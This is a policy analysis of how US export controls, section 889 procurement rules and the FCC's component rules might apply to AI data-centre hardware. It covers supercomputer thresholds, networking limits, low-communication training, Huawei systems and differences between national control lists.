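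Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to avoid this requirement. BIS normally presumes denial for users headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, but it reviews an application case by case if a foreign-made product outside the control performs the same function, which could help a seller of network cards. BIS presumes approval for buyers headquartered in the United States or a close ally, unless a company from Group D:5 or Macau owns a majority of the buyer.

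The supercomputer rule depends on the machine's location. BIS extended it in October 2023 from China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5, but it still does not cover a supercomputer that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia. The rule adds little for a cluster of Nvidia accelerators in China, because the accelerators already need a licence. It matters more for a site such as Huawei's at Horinger, where the accelerators are Chinese but the operator might want American host processors or network cards.

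### Does an AI cluster count as a supercomputer?

The thresholds mentioned earlier are 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet. BIS explains this volume by assuming racks of 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. Each takes up 104 cubic feet, so 400 of them fill the envelope and cover 6,400 square feet of floor. The envelope may include the empty space between racks and can extend over adjacent floors.

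A Blackwell accelerator in a GB200 rack does roughly 80 to 90 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and half as many at 64 bits. The calculation for the 32-bit limit is:

- Accelerators needed: 200,000 trillion ÷ 80 to 90 trillion ≈ 2,200 to 2,500
- Racks needed: 31 to 35
- Volume of 35 racks: 35 × 104 = 3,640 cubic feet, or about 9 per cent of the envelope

The 64-bit limit gives the same number of racks, because the limit and the chip's speed both halve. The 1,134-rack example cluster has more than 30 times the necessary speed. It would also meet the definition in almost any sensible layout, since 35 racks could each occupy 183 square feet of floor and still fit within the envelope. An operator could try to avoid meeting the definition by spreading the racks further apart, but the cluster would then need more than 200,000 square feet and much more optical fibre.

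Smaller clusters can fall below the limit and still train capable models. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for V3 have a combined 32-bit speed of about 137 petaflops, so as a separate system they would not count as a supercomputer.

The definition also measures 32-bit and 64-bit speed, whereas developers do most AI training at 16 bits or fewer. BIS wrote it for supercomputers that do scientific and engineering work, which often needs higher precision. Chip designers have concentrated on speeding up the 16-bit and shorter operations used in AI. From the H100 to the Blackwell in a GB200 rack, 16-bit speed rose about 2.5 times, while 32-bit speed rose by only about a fifth to a third. If a designer left out most of the 32-bit and 64-bit circuits, a large cluster of the resulting chips could train a frontier model without meeting the definition.

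### Should regulators control networking?

The argument for controlling networking equipment is that a developer with 80,000 chips but no fast network has many small clusters and no obvious way to train one large model. American companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, design many of the fastest switch chips. Network controls could also hinder clusters that chip controls miss, because a buyer who relies on many small uncontrolled chips depends more on the network.

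The first of three practical difficulties is that ordinary data centres use the same goods. Cloud companies buy 400-gigabit Ethernet for storage, video and databases, so a speed threshold low enough to affect AI clusters would also require licences for a great deal of unrelated trade.

Non-US suppliers are the second difficulty, and probably the decisive one for exports to China. Zhongji Innolight, a Chinese company, is among the world's largest makers of optical transceivers and sells to American cloud companies. Huawei makes its own switches, and its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend accelerators in one scale-up network, more than five times the number in a GB200 rack. A US licence requirement for transceivers would have little effect on China, which exports them. Controls on the fastest switches would have more effect, although Chinese buyers could accept slower ones or use Huawei's.

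The third is DeepSeek's experience. Its engineers worked around the slower links that Nvidia fitted to meet the 2022 limit, but those links still ran at 400 gigabytes a second. This shows that developers can adapt to a modest cut, but it is weaker evidence that they could adapt to a severe one.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how an inspector verifying an AI treaty could confirm that a known data centre is not doing a large training run. One of the methods they find most promising is to keep fast links inside a small group of chips, or pod, and severely restrict the data that can enter or leave it. Their example is a pod of 128 chips with enough external bandwidth for inference (running a finished model) but too little for training.

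The method works because the two activities send very different amounts of data. In inference, text enters and leaves the pod as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each needs only a few bytes. In training, a pod has to share its proposed change to every weight. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained in steps of 30 seconds, shows how a limit could make a large run about 100 times slower:

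- Data each pod sends per step, at 2 bytes per weight: 1 terabyte
- Time at full speed (128 ports of 400 gigabits a second): about 0.16 seconds
- Time with a limit of 2.7 gigabits a second for the whole pod: about 3,000 seconds
- Inference traffic that the same limit allows, at 4 bytes per token: about 84 million tokens a second

A 30-second step would take about 50 minutes, and 128 chips could produce far fewer than the 84 million tokens. The effect grows with model size, so the limit would hinder a developer training a small model much less.

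Scher and Thiergart think that existing technology would need only minor changes and that inspectors would not have to see the operator's code. But inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, because an operator could restore the bandwidth by adding cables. Classifying a switch for export provides neither. A regulator could perhaps make a bandwidth limit a condition of a licence for chips meant for inference, but would then have to inspect the site for years. The proposal also assumes that pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, is the activity to prevent. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that governments may later need to focus on inference or on post-training, the training done after pre-training.

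### Training with little communication

Developers can also change the training method so that chips communicate less. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then the groups share and average the changes to their weights and continue from the result. With eight groups, DiLoCo matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

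The method would remove most of the slowdown for the hypothetical pods. Each pod would compute for 500 steps, or 15,000 seconds, and then spend 3,000 seconds sharing its changes. The run would take 20 per cent longer, compared with 100 times longer under ordinary training. An inspector would have to reduce the limit to about 5 megabits a second to restore the original slowdown. That would leave each chip roughly 1,300 tokens a second, which could start to restrict a busy inference service.

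This calculation assumes favorable conditions for the evader. The example cluster would have about 640 pods, whereas DeepMind got its result with eight groups and small models. Averaging tends to work less well as the number of groups grows, because each group learns from a smaller share of the data between exchanges.

Actual training runs across distant sites have been far below frontier scale. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 eight-GPU servers on three continents. The hardware was computing 83 to 96 per cent of the time. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, which is roughly 1/8,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Nous Research, another American company, began training a 40-billion-weight model over the internet in May 2025.

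Frontier developers have also trained models across multiple sites, but not necessarily over slow links. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and that its network was fast enough for ordinary synchronised training.

With low-communication training, a regulator can no longer infer from a slow link between two sites that they are working separately. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, and partly for this reason they recommend tracking chips instead of looking for data centres. Each site still needs fast internal links, because it has to train a large model across many chips. An order for thousands of InfiniBand switches is therefore still a reason to ask what the buyer is building, but it does not prove that the buyer is training a model, since companies also use fast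 scale-up networks to run large models for customers.

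## What would a “substantial or essential component” test cover in an AI cluster?

Companies can usually export power shelves, pumps and optical transceivers without a licence, although a training cluster cannot run without them. A regulator who wanted to cover these parts could ask whether the system needs them. US procurement law already has wording for that question in section 889 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Congress wrote section 889 to keep telecoms and surveillance equipment from certain Chinese companies out of the US government's supply chain.

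### What section 889 prohibits

Section 889 covers all telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It also covers telecoms and video surveillance equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when it is used for purposes such as public safety or guarding government buildings. The same rules apply to the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and the Secretary of Defense can add companies that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government.

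Contractors call the two prohibitions Part A and Part B. Part A, in force since August 2019, bars agencies from buying a product or service that uses covered equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of any system. Part B, in force since August 2020, bars agencies from signing a contract with a company that uses such products, even if only in work unrelated to the government.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases, defines a substantial or essential component as "any component necessary for the proper function or performance" of equipment, a system or a service (*4.2101 Definitions*, 2026). The definition gives "substantial" and "essential" one shared meaning, and it doesn't specify how much worse a system has to perform without a part before that part counts as necessary.

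Both prohibitions also apply when covered equipment serves as "critical technology", a term defined much more exactly than "substantial or essential component". The definition refers to published lists, including items that BIS controls for reasons such as regional stability, one of its reasons for controlling advanced AI chips. Procurement officials therefore already use the export control list for one half of the test and the one-line definition of a component for the other.

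The wording may soon change. *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* describes a proposal to move the government's security prohibitions into one part of the regulation, with a single "do not buy" list and revised definitions. The Defense Department has already put its section 889 text in a new part of its rules, through Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026).

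### Who decides what is essential?

Congress made two exceptions, which appear in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021). Contractors may provide a service that connects to someone else's facilities, such as roaming on another company's phone network. They may also provide telecoms equipment that cannot route user data or let anyone see it.

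The interim rule for Part B, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), applied the roaming exception to services that the government buys but not to services that a contractor uses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), a business lobby group, objected that American phone companies must by law connect with other networks, some of which have Huawei equipment.

A company checks whether it is affected by making a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for information it already has about who made its equipment. This doesn't require an internal or outside audit. If the company finds nothing, it can declare that it doesn't use covered equipment. If it finds covered equipment while carrying out a contract, it has one business day to report the basic details and ten more to describe what it has done about the problem.

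It was unclear who decides which parts are essential. Alan Chvotkin of the Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, asked where that decision gets made, according to Nextgov's *Government Reduces Representation Burdens for Supply Chain Rule Banning Some Chinese Equipment*. In practice the contractor has to decide first, and an inaccurate declaration is a breach of contract that can lead to termination. Nextgov's *Comments on Government Supply Chain Rule Push for Better Definitions* reports that BSA, a software industry group, warned that a company could lose business because an agency disagreed with its judgement.

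The Chamber asked whether an employee's personal smartphone counts when used for work. It proposed limiting the definition to components used to fulfill the contract and excluding personal devices. It also objected to the word "uses" appearing twice in Part B. A company could lose its government contracts because it sends parcels through a foreign mail service that has Huawei equipment in its network.

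According to the Internet Association, a trade group, the official declaration form asked contractors whether they used covered equipment but left out the words "substantial or essential". Contractors then had less need to decide which parts were essential, but they had to look for all covered equipment.

The agencies estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. About $11 billion of the first-year figure was paperwork, based on 102,792 companies each completing 378 declarations and spending three hours on each. The government began accepting one declaration a year in October 2020, which should have removed much of that cost. But the agencies had no reliable figures for the cost of tracking equipment through a company or replacing it, which the Chamber argued would be the most expensive steps.

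### Reversing the direction

Unlike export controls, which keep domestic parts from going abroad, section 889 keeps foreign parts out. BIS controls AI chips and servers using performance thresholds, what a product contains and value shares. It doesn't use the phrase "substantial or essential component", so applying that test to an AI cluster is hypothetical. Procurement officials also treat the two bodies of law as separate, and warned in the 2020 interim rule that a section 889 waiver doesn't authorise any exports.

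A part that poses a security risk when bought from abroad may not be worth controlling as an export. A cheap Huawei chip in a government router may be a serious risk because someone could use it to read or disrupt traffic. Exporting an accelerator is dangerous because it adds to the buyer's computing power. A cheap chip that manages a rack's fans could be a good place to hide a spying device, but withholding it would do little to stop a foreign developer who can buy one elsewhere.

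Section 889 also starts with a list of suspect companies. An agency first asks whether Huawei or another listed company made a part, and only then whether the system needs it. The definition of "substantial or essential component" can be broad because the list already excludes most of the world's equipment from the test. An export regulator that borrowed only the definition would need another way to limit which parts it covers.

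There are at least three ways to do so, with very different results:

- The regulator could control a system when a chip that is already controlled is necessary to it. This would add nothing to the containment test, under which one such chip is enough whether or not the system needs it.
- The regulator could control a foreign system when any American part is necessary to it. The server described earlier, with eight uncontrolled foreign accelerators and a $2,000 American network card, would then need a licence for China, although the card is 2 per cent of its price.
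- The regulator could require a licence for each necessary part when a company ships it separately. A supplier would then need permission to export a pump.

Only the last two would extend existing controls much, and both depend on which parts count as necessary.

### One rack under the literal definition

Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB200 rack, for example, has many parts that are necessary for its proper function. It cannot run without the accelerators, the memory inside them, host processors, power shelves or coolant. It also needs pumps to move the coolant, whether the pumps are in the rack or beside it. Fans must cool the parts that the liquid doesn't reach, and the trays need a frame to plug into.

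The nine switch trays and the copper backplane are slightly less clear cases. Without them, each compute tray would still work as a small computer with four accelerators. But customers buy the rack so that its 72 accelerators can work almost as a single accelerator, so the switches are necessary for the rack's proper performance. The definition leaves out very little, perhaps labels, decorative panels and status lights.

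The wording also leaves unclear whether to test each unit or each kind of part, and what counts as "performance". Six power shelves of 33 kilowatts can supply 198 kilowatts, but the rack draws about 124, which four shelves could cover. No single shelf is necessary, yet the rack fails without any. The same is true of accelerators. A rack that loses one compute tray still has 68 of its 72 accelerators and is about 6 per cent slower, which an operator might hardly notice. But if "performance" means the advertised performance, all 72 are necessary. A regulator would probably have to test kinds of part, because otherwise a supplier could ship the accelerators one at a time and argue that none was essential.

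The result also depends on what counts as the system. The definition applies to "a piece of equipment, system, or service", and an AI cluster is all of these at different scales. A single rack can compute without its network cards, but 1,134 racks cannot train one model together without them. If the system is the cluster, the optical transceivers, storage and scale-out switches are also necessary. If it is the service of renting out computing power, the transformers, the building's cooling plant and perhaps the billing software are necessary too.

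On this reading, the definition is broader for an AI cluster than section 889 is for a government office. Section 889 covers only telecoms and surveillance equipment, and it exempts telecoms equipment that cannot route or reveal user data. If Huawei sold pumps, for example, section 889 would not keep them out of a federal data centre.

### Four narrower readings

A regulator could keep the idea of an essential component and limit it in several ways.

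A closed list would name the parts that count. For this rack, those might be accelerators, HBM and scale-up switches, the three kinds of hardware with no ordinary commercial use. Exporters could apply the list easily, and it is close to what BIS already does, except that BIS controls scale-up switches through an older entry written for other computers. But a closed list goes out of date, as BIS's delay of more than two years in adding HBM showed.

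A value-share test would count a part as substantial if it made up, for example, a quarter of the system's price. In Bernstein's figures for a whole data centre, accelerators account for 39 per cent of the cost and mechanical and electrical systems for close to a third. Excluding the mechanical and electrical systems roughly leaves the racks and their network. Accelerators then make up about 58 per cent and are the only part to pass, with all networking equipment at 19 per cent and host processors at 4 or 5 per cent.

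The result depends on how the regulator groups the parts. At a 15 per cent threshold, networking passes as a group, but switches alone, at about 4 or 5 per cent, do not. If the system is the whole data centre, power and cooling together pass the 25 per cent threshold, but no single transformer or pump comes close. Prices reflect scarcity and profit as well as importance. Nvidia could cut its accelerator prices, or a memory shortage could push HBM above the threshold, without any change in what the rack can do.

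A share of performance seems closer to the purpose of the controls, but there is more than one way to calculate it. Accelerators account for nearly all of the rack's TPP, and memory and switches for none. If a part's share is instead the performance lost when it is removed, the accelerators, memory, power and cooling each account for 100 per cent, because the rack stops without any one of them.

A compromise is to ask how much slower training becomes when a kind of part runs at half speed. Suppose one training step takes 100 milliseconds, made up of 60 for arithmetic, 25 for waiting on memory and 15 for waiting on the network, with no overlap between them:

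- Arithmetic at half speed: 120 + 25 + 15 = 160 milliseconds, or 60 per cent longer
- Memory at half speed: 60 + 50 + 15 = 125 milliseconds, or 25 per cent longer
- Network at half speed: 60 + 25 + 30 = 115 milliseconds, or 15 per cent longer

With a threshold of 20 per cent, accelerators and memory would be essential and switches would not. These numbers are invented, and real ones would vary with the model, the software and the number of racks. When a trained model is answering questions, memory could easily matter most, as the earlier comparison of the H20 and H100 showed. A seller could choose whichever workload made its product look least important.

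The last reading counts a part as essential only if the buyer cannot get a working substitute. It fits the purpose of export controls most closely, because withholding a part that the buyer can easily replace loses the seller a sale and hardly slows the buyer down. BIS already considers foreign substitutes when it reviews applications under its supercomputer control.

Even so, the regulator has to settle who the buyer is, who else could supply the part and how long a replacement may take. Host processors are easy to classify as replaceable because several companies make them, although an operator could not simply put an x86 chip into a tray designed for Nvidia's own processor. A competent metalworking company could probably copy a custom cold plate. Two of the three HBM makers are Korean, so an American rule that did not also bind them would leave a buyer with alternatives. Whether accelerators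 are replaceable depends on the buyer, because a German cloud company can choose between Nvidia and AMD, while a Chinese one mostly has to buy from Huawei or get a licence.

The table applies each reading to the GB200 rack, using a threshold of one quarter for value and for arithmetic and assuming that a Chinese buyer needs a replacement within a year. The entries are judgements, and those in the last column are the least certain.

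| Part of the rack | Necessary for proper function or performance? | On a closed list? | A quarter of the value? | A quarter of the arithmetic? | Hard to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HBM | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scale-up switch trays | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Copper backplane | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Host processors | Yes | No | No | No | No |
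| Network cards | Yes, in a cluster | No | No | No | No |
| Storage drives | Usually | No | No | No | No |
| Power shelves | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cold plates and coolant pipes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Pumps and fans | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Frame and brackets | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Labels and status lights | No | No | No | No | No |

The first column includes almost the whole rack, while the value and arithmetic columns include only the accelerators. The closed list and the substitute reading agree on the three main parts and differ only over custom pieces of metal and cable. That agreement partly depends on supply conditions in 2026. If a Chinese company began making HBM in large quantities, the substitute reading would no longer cover HBM, but a closed list would include it until someone changed the list.

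### The FCC's rule on logic-bearing components

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) faced a similar choice this year. It has to authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States, and it may not authorise equipment on its Covered List, which includes the products of the five companies in section 889. Until recently, a manufacturer could still put most kinds of Huawei component inside its own device and get approval.

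FCC commissioners closed most of that gap on 22 July 2026 with *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The FCC will no longer authorise a device that includes a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a listed company if it would have refused the same device made entirely by that company. The rule covers new applications, and devices already authorised can stay on sale.

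The FCC does not ask whether the device needs the component. It defines the term by a physical property. A component is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and generates and uses timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, or if it uses radio-frequency energy to process data. The FCC adapted this wording from its long-standing definition of a digital device. It also gives paired examples:

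- A plain battery cell is outside the definition, but a battery management system probably falls within it.
- A bare motor is outside, but a motor with a digital controller probably falls within it.
- Housings, screws, simple wiring and resistors are all outside.

On the GB200 rack, this definition would cover the accelerators, processors, switches, network cards and storage drives, and almost certainly the memory. It would leave out the copper cables, cold plates and frame, but would probably include the power shelves, which usually have digital controllers, and any pump or fan with electronic speed control. The definition is narrower than the procurement one but still much too broad for an export control, because a digital controller is a good sign that someone could tamper with a part, which is the FCC's concern, but tells us little about whether the part adds computing power.

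The FCC also heard complaints that the term was vague. CTIA, which represents wireless companies, said manufacturers could not tell from it which equipment they could no longer get authorised, and Garmin, which makes navigation devices, asked for clear boundaries. The FCC responded with the definition and examples, and gave its Office of Engineering and Technology the power to answer questions about particular components. Contractors under section 889 have no comparable office to ask. Such an office is probably the most useful feature for an export regulator to copy.

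The commissioners also considered banning every component from listed companies. They rejected the idea because manufacturers would have to trace thousands of inputs and redesign many products, which could raise prices and cause shortages. But in the same document they proposed such a ban for public comment and asked whether it would be simpler to follow. It might be, since companies would no longer need to know whether a part was logic-bearing, but they would have to identify the maker of every part, including screws.

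The FCC estimates that all the measures it adopted in July will have a one-time cost of no more than $300 million and then cost less than $40 million a year. This is far below the estimate for section 889, but the FCC calculated both of its figures only from the costs to online marketplaces and their sellers, who have to display an identification number for each device. It gives no separate figure for components, but expects those costs to be small because few products contain parts from listed companies.

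### Bills of materials, white-labelling and "produced by"

Any component test requires someone to know what is inside the product. The FCC proposes that applicants file a hardware bill of materials, a signed list of a device's components, and an equivalent list for software. The hardware list would give each component's maker and place of manufacture, and the percentage of component value from each place. The company would have to update it within 30 days of a change. The FCC estimates the cost at up to $10,000 per hardware product and under $5,000 per software program, and assumes that about half of the equipment submitted for approval already meets the requirement. It has asked companies for better figures.

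Ten thousand dollars is trivial for a rack that sells for millions. A server maker with such a list would also have much of the information it needs to calculate the share of US content for BIS. The two calculations would not match exactly, because BIS counts only parts that would need a licence for the particular destination. The FCC is also considering a shorter list, limited to logic-bearing components or to named parts such as semiconductors and optical transceivers.

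White-labelling, or selling one company's product under another's brand, can defeat any rule based on who made a part. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed flaws in Eken doorbell cameras that let hackers watch people's homes. An FCC commissioner began a public investigation, and 12 days later a company called Converge Beauty obtained new identification numbers for electrically identical cameras. Eken employees had signed the application. The FCC says it has no quick way to find every relabelled version of a device, so it is considering whether to make applicants list all the companies that produced a device and all known identical products.

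Relabelling is much less effective against a test based on function, because a relabelled accelerator is still necessary to the rack. But if the regulator counts only American parts, a supplier could evade the test by hiding where a pump came from.

The FCC's proposed definition of "produced by" would have larger effects if BIS borrowed it. A company would count as a producer if it had substantial responsibility for any major stage, including design, manufacturing, assembly or development, and a device could have several producers. Nvidia and TSMC would both count as producers of an H100. A regulator that treated every part with an American producer as American would count Nvidia's Taiwan-made chips in full, whereas BIS's value calculation normally counts them as zero because it depends on US origin.

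Companies disagree about how broad the definition should be. Eagle Electronics, an American maker of communications modules, wants the FCC to exclude cases in which a foreign company supplied only the original design and an American company now controls the product and its software updates. Telit Cinterion, another module maker, wants to include any company that signs a device's firmware or controls its updates. The export equivalent would be a Chinese accelerator based partly on licensed American designs, which would have an American producer under the broad definition but might not under Eagle's.

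For products from whole countries, the FCC is considering tests based on value shares and lists of components. It proposes to treat a device as foreign-produced unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65 per cent of component cost, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. Its list of critical drone components "includes, but is not limited to" eight kinds, from flight controllers to motors. The FCC limits the list by purpose, so it covers a camera designed mainly for drones but not one with many uses. A similar limit would exclude an AI rack's ordinary pumps but might still cover a custom cold plate.

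### Does the test work better than a number?

The best argument for a function test is that designers cannot easily avoid it by changing a specification. Nvidia's changes to produce the A800, H800 and H20 did not make the chips any less necessary to the servers containing them, so a regulator using a function test would not have had to rewrite it after each new product.

But the accelerators in a small university server are also necessary to that server, as the graphics card in a gaming PC is to playing games. The procurement definition identifies which parts of a system matter, but not which systems matter. To resist redesign of the parts without also covering these systems, the regulator would have to define a frontier AI cluster, most likely by its total TPP or its power consumption. Companies could then design around that threshold by building slightly smaller clusters.

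Vagueness is a more serious problem for exports than for procurement. An exporter who misjudges the EAR can face heavy fines or prison, while a contractor who misjudges section 889 may lose a contract. The procurement standard of reasonable inquiry would be too weak for exports, because a pump distributor could search its own records honestly and find nothing about who would end up using the pumps. Exporters would also have less protection from the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", a term from section 889, as "unjustifiably broad", but Congress has exempted most export control decisions from that kind of court review.

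Paperwork alone would not burden companies building clusters much. At the government's 2020 assumption of three hours and $94.76 an hour, a declaration costs about $284, so 10,000 of them would cost $2.8 million, less than half of Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million for one rack. Waiting for licences would probably cost more. The burden would be worse for companies that sell the same pumps to breweries and hospitals, because they would have to study a rule that rarely affects them. For section 889, the government assumed that each of 387,967 registered vendors would spend 20 hours reading one new provision, costing $735 million in total.

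The most workable version would probably combine the definition with an end-use control. BIS could require a licence for any necessary part, including one classified as EAR99, when the seller knows that it is for a cluster above a stated size in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The supercomputer control already works much like this for listed items. Sales to other buyers, such as breweries, would be unaffected, and exporters would have to decide what is essential only once they knew about the cluster. But China makes its own transformers, pumps and transceivers, so a developer there could replace most of the newly controlled parts with domestic ones. The accelerators and fast switches, which are harder to replace, are mostly controlled already.

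## Where do component tests fail when a system mixes suppliers?

Huawei makes accelerators, host processors and switches, so China can replace more than pumps and transceivers. Huawei combines these parts in systems that compete with Nvidia's racks, although each Huawei accelerator is much slower than an Nvidia one. Component tests are hard to apply to systems like these and to any cluster whose parts come from several companies and countries.

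### Making up for weak chips

Huawei introduced the CloudMatrix 384 in April 2025, when Nvidia's GB200 rack was its main competitor. The table uses estimates SemiAnalysis published that month, except for the GB200's memory size, which comes from Nvidia.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 Ascend 910C | 72 Blackwell |
| 16-bit speed per accelerator (petaflops) | 0.78 | 2.5 |
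| 16-bit speed of the system (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 49 | 13.4 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |

Huawei's Ascend 910C is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell, but the Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's because it has many more chips. Huawei links them with about 6,900 optical transceivers, while Nvidia uses copper inside its rack. The Huawei system needs 2.3 times as much power for the same peak speed.

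The 90-day training run in the earlier example needed about 184,000 petaflops of peak speed. By SemiAnalysis's figures, that would take about 1,020 GB200 racks drawing 148 megawatts, or 615 CloudMatrix systems drawing 344 megawatts. The extra electricity would be expensive, but China has been adding generating capacity quickly, so a developer there could probably get it.

Peak speed somewhat overstates how well Huawei's Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Nvidia's older H200 generally keeps an advantage over the Ascend series in software, large-scale networking and performance per watt. They add that the gap narrows when engineers tune the Chinese hardware and software closely together.

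In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 accelerators, scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Huawei rates each new chip at one petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C. The new chip is slower by BIS's main measure than the one it replaces, so the system's gain comes from the number of chips and the links between them. Huawei claimed that the system would have 6.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 accelerators.

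A limit on each chip's speed cannot stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips to compensate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls depend on preventing this but don't themselves provide a way to do it. American chips raise the same problem. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent policy changes could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The smaller figure is roughly the performance ratio between Nvidia's B300 and H200, so a buyer would need three to four H200s to match each B300, before allowing for a larger network.

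The best reply is that compensating for weaker chips takes more of the parts that are hardest to get. Matching one GB200 rack takes about 231 Ascend 910Cs, which contain about 1,850 stacks of HBM, compared with 576 in the Nvidia rack. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had relied on dies from TSMC and on Samsung memory stockpiled before the December 2024 control. Chinese production is also limited. According to Tang and Tran, the million or so H200s that the January 2026 policy could allow into China are more than twice the number of comparable accelerators that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The 236,000 Ascends in the 615 systems would use around half of that output.

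This makes a good case for controlling HBM and chip-making equipment as well as accelerators, but the case depends on China's factories staying behind. Huawei says the Atlas 950's chips will use HBM of its own design. If it can make enough, the US control on HBM will matter much less.

### Suppliers that see only their own orders

Both the supercomputer control and the new data-centre control depend on what the seller knows. A buyer can divide the order among sellers so that none of them learns enough to trigger either control.

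Suppose a Chinese company wants American host processors for a large cluster of Ascend chips, and needs 41,000 of them, as the example training cluster did. If it orders through 20 unrelated distributors, each receives an order for 2,050 processors, enough for about 1,000 ordinary two-processor servers. A web-hosting company might place the same order. The transceiver supplier could learn more from the size of its order, but plain transceivers are not on the supercomputer list, so the supplier would not need a licence under that control even if it guessed what the order was for.

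The same thing can happen with accelerators and the November rule's threshold of 12 million TPP for data centres. Suppose a German site rents all its computing power to Chinese companies. One reseller could supply 400 H200s, totalling 6.3 million TPP, and another 300 AMD MI325Xs, also totalling about 6.3 million. Neither order reaches the threshold, but together they exceed it.

BIS tries to solve this by making sellers ask the operator, who knows what is in the building. In Note 3 of the rule, BIS tells sellers to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the restricted use until the seller resolves the doubt. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026)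 advises suppliers not to treat missing customer information as evidence that they need no licence. The firm also notes that the rule covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company, so operators may have to amend their contracts to learn whom their customers work for.

This improves on asking each supplier to guess, but Note 3 focuses on who the customers are. A reseller could learn who owns every tenant and still not know how many chips a rival had installed, unless it also asked about the site's total computing power. The reseller also has to rely on the operator's answer.

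Bills of materials are the obvious remedy, and the FCC has proposed them for individual devices. A cluster has no single manufacturer to file one, so the operator would have to do it, and could list every accelerator, switch and processor on the site with its supplier. Much of this information already exists. Ansari reports that cloud providers record accelerator types, hours used, network layout and power consumption for billing. But each provider's records cover only its own business, so they leave out companies that own their hardware.

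Public information gives some idea of how much a regulator could piece together. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the sites of only 15 per cent. Epoch was looking for large facilities, and a government with access to sales records could do better. Ownership is still much easier to trace than location, and a processor distributor could not learn from either what its customer was building. Operator filings would probably help most in countries that cooperate with the United States, because an operator in China that wanted to hide a supercomputer would have no reason to file accurately.

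### Parts under different national lists

Most governments with dual-use controls start from the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which goods to control. Its members include South Korea, Japan and every EU state except Cyprus. Taiwan is not a member but models its list on the EU's. Changing the Wassenaar list requires every member's agreement, including Russia's, so since 2022 governments have increasingly added controls outside the arrangement.

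The common list long measured computers by their speed at 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of most processors by 0.3 and sets a limit of 70 trillion weighted operations a second. An H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a server with eight of them scores about 82 trillion and would probably need a licence. A single H100 sold on its own scores about 10 trillion and would not. A server full of accelerators without 64-bit circuits scores zero, even if it trains models well.

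The table compares the lists as they stood at the end of 2025. Governments revise them most years, and the limits for similar items may differ from list to list.

| | Accelerators | HBM | Fast switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Speed and density limits in 3A090 | Dedicated entry, 3A090.c | 4A003.g |
| European Union | Advanced computing chips and assemblies, added in November 2025 | No dedicated entry | Same common entry |
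| Japan | Advanced chips, added in 2025 | No dedicated entry | Same common entry |
| South Korea | Mostly the common computer entry | Controls on some design and manufacturing know-how | Same common entry |
| Taiwan | List modelled on the EU's, and licences for sales to Huawei | No dedicated entry | Same common entry |

The lists are most alike in how they cover switches, which matter less to training than accelerators do. All five include the older entry for equipment that combines the performance of separate computers. None controls ordinary optical transceivers by speed.

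The clearest gap is in controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea requires permission or notification before companies transfer certain advanced memory know-how abroad, but has no counterpart to the US entry for finished stacks. If a Korean company sold HBM to a Chinese accelerator designer, it would normally need an American licence because its factory uses American equipment, but Korean customs officers would have no matching entry under which to stop the shipment. The United States would have to rely on the company to comply, or on being able to punish it afterwards.

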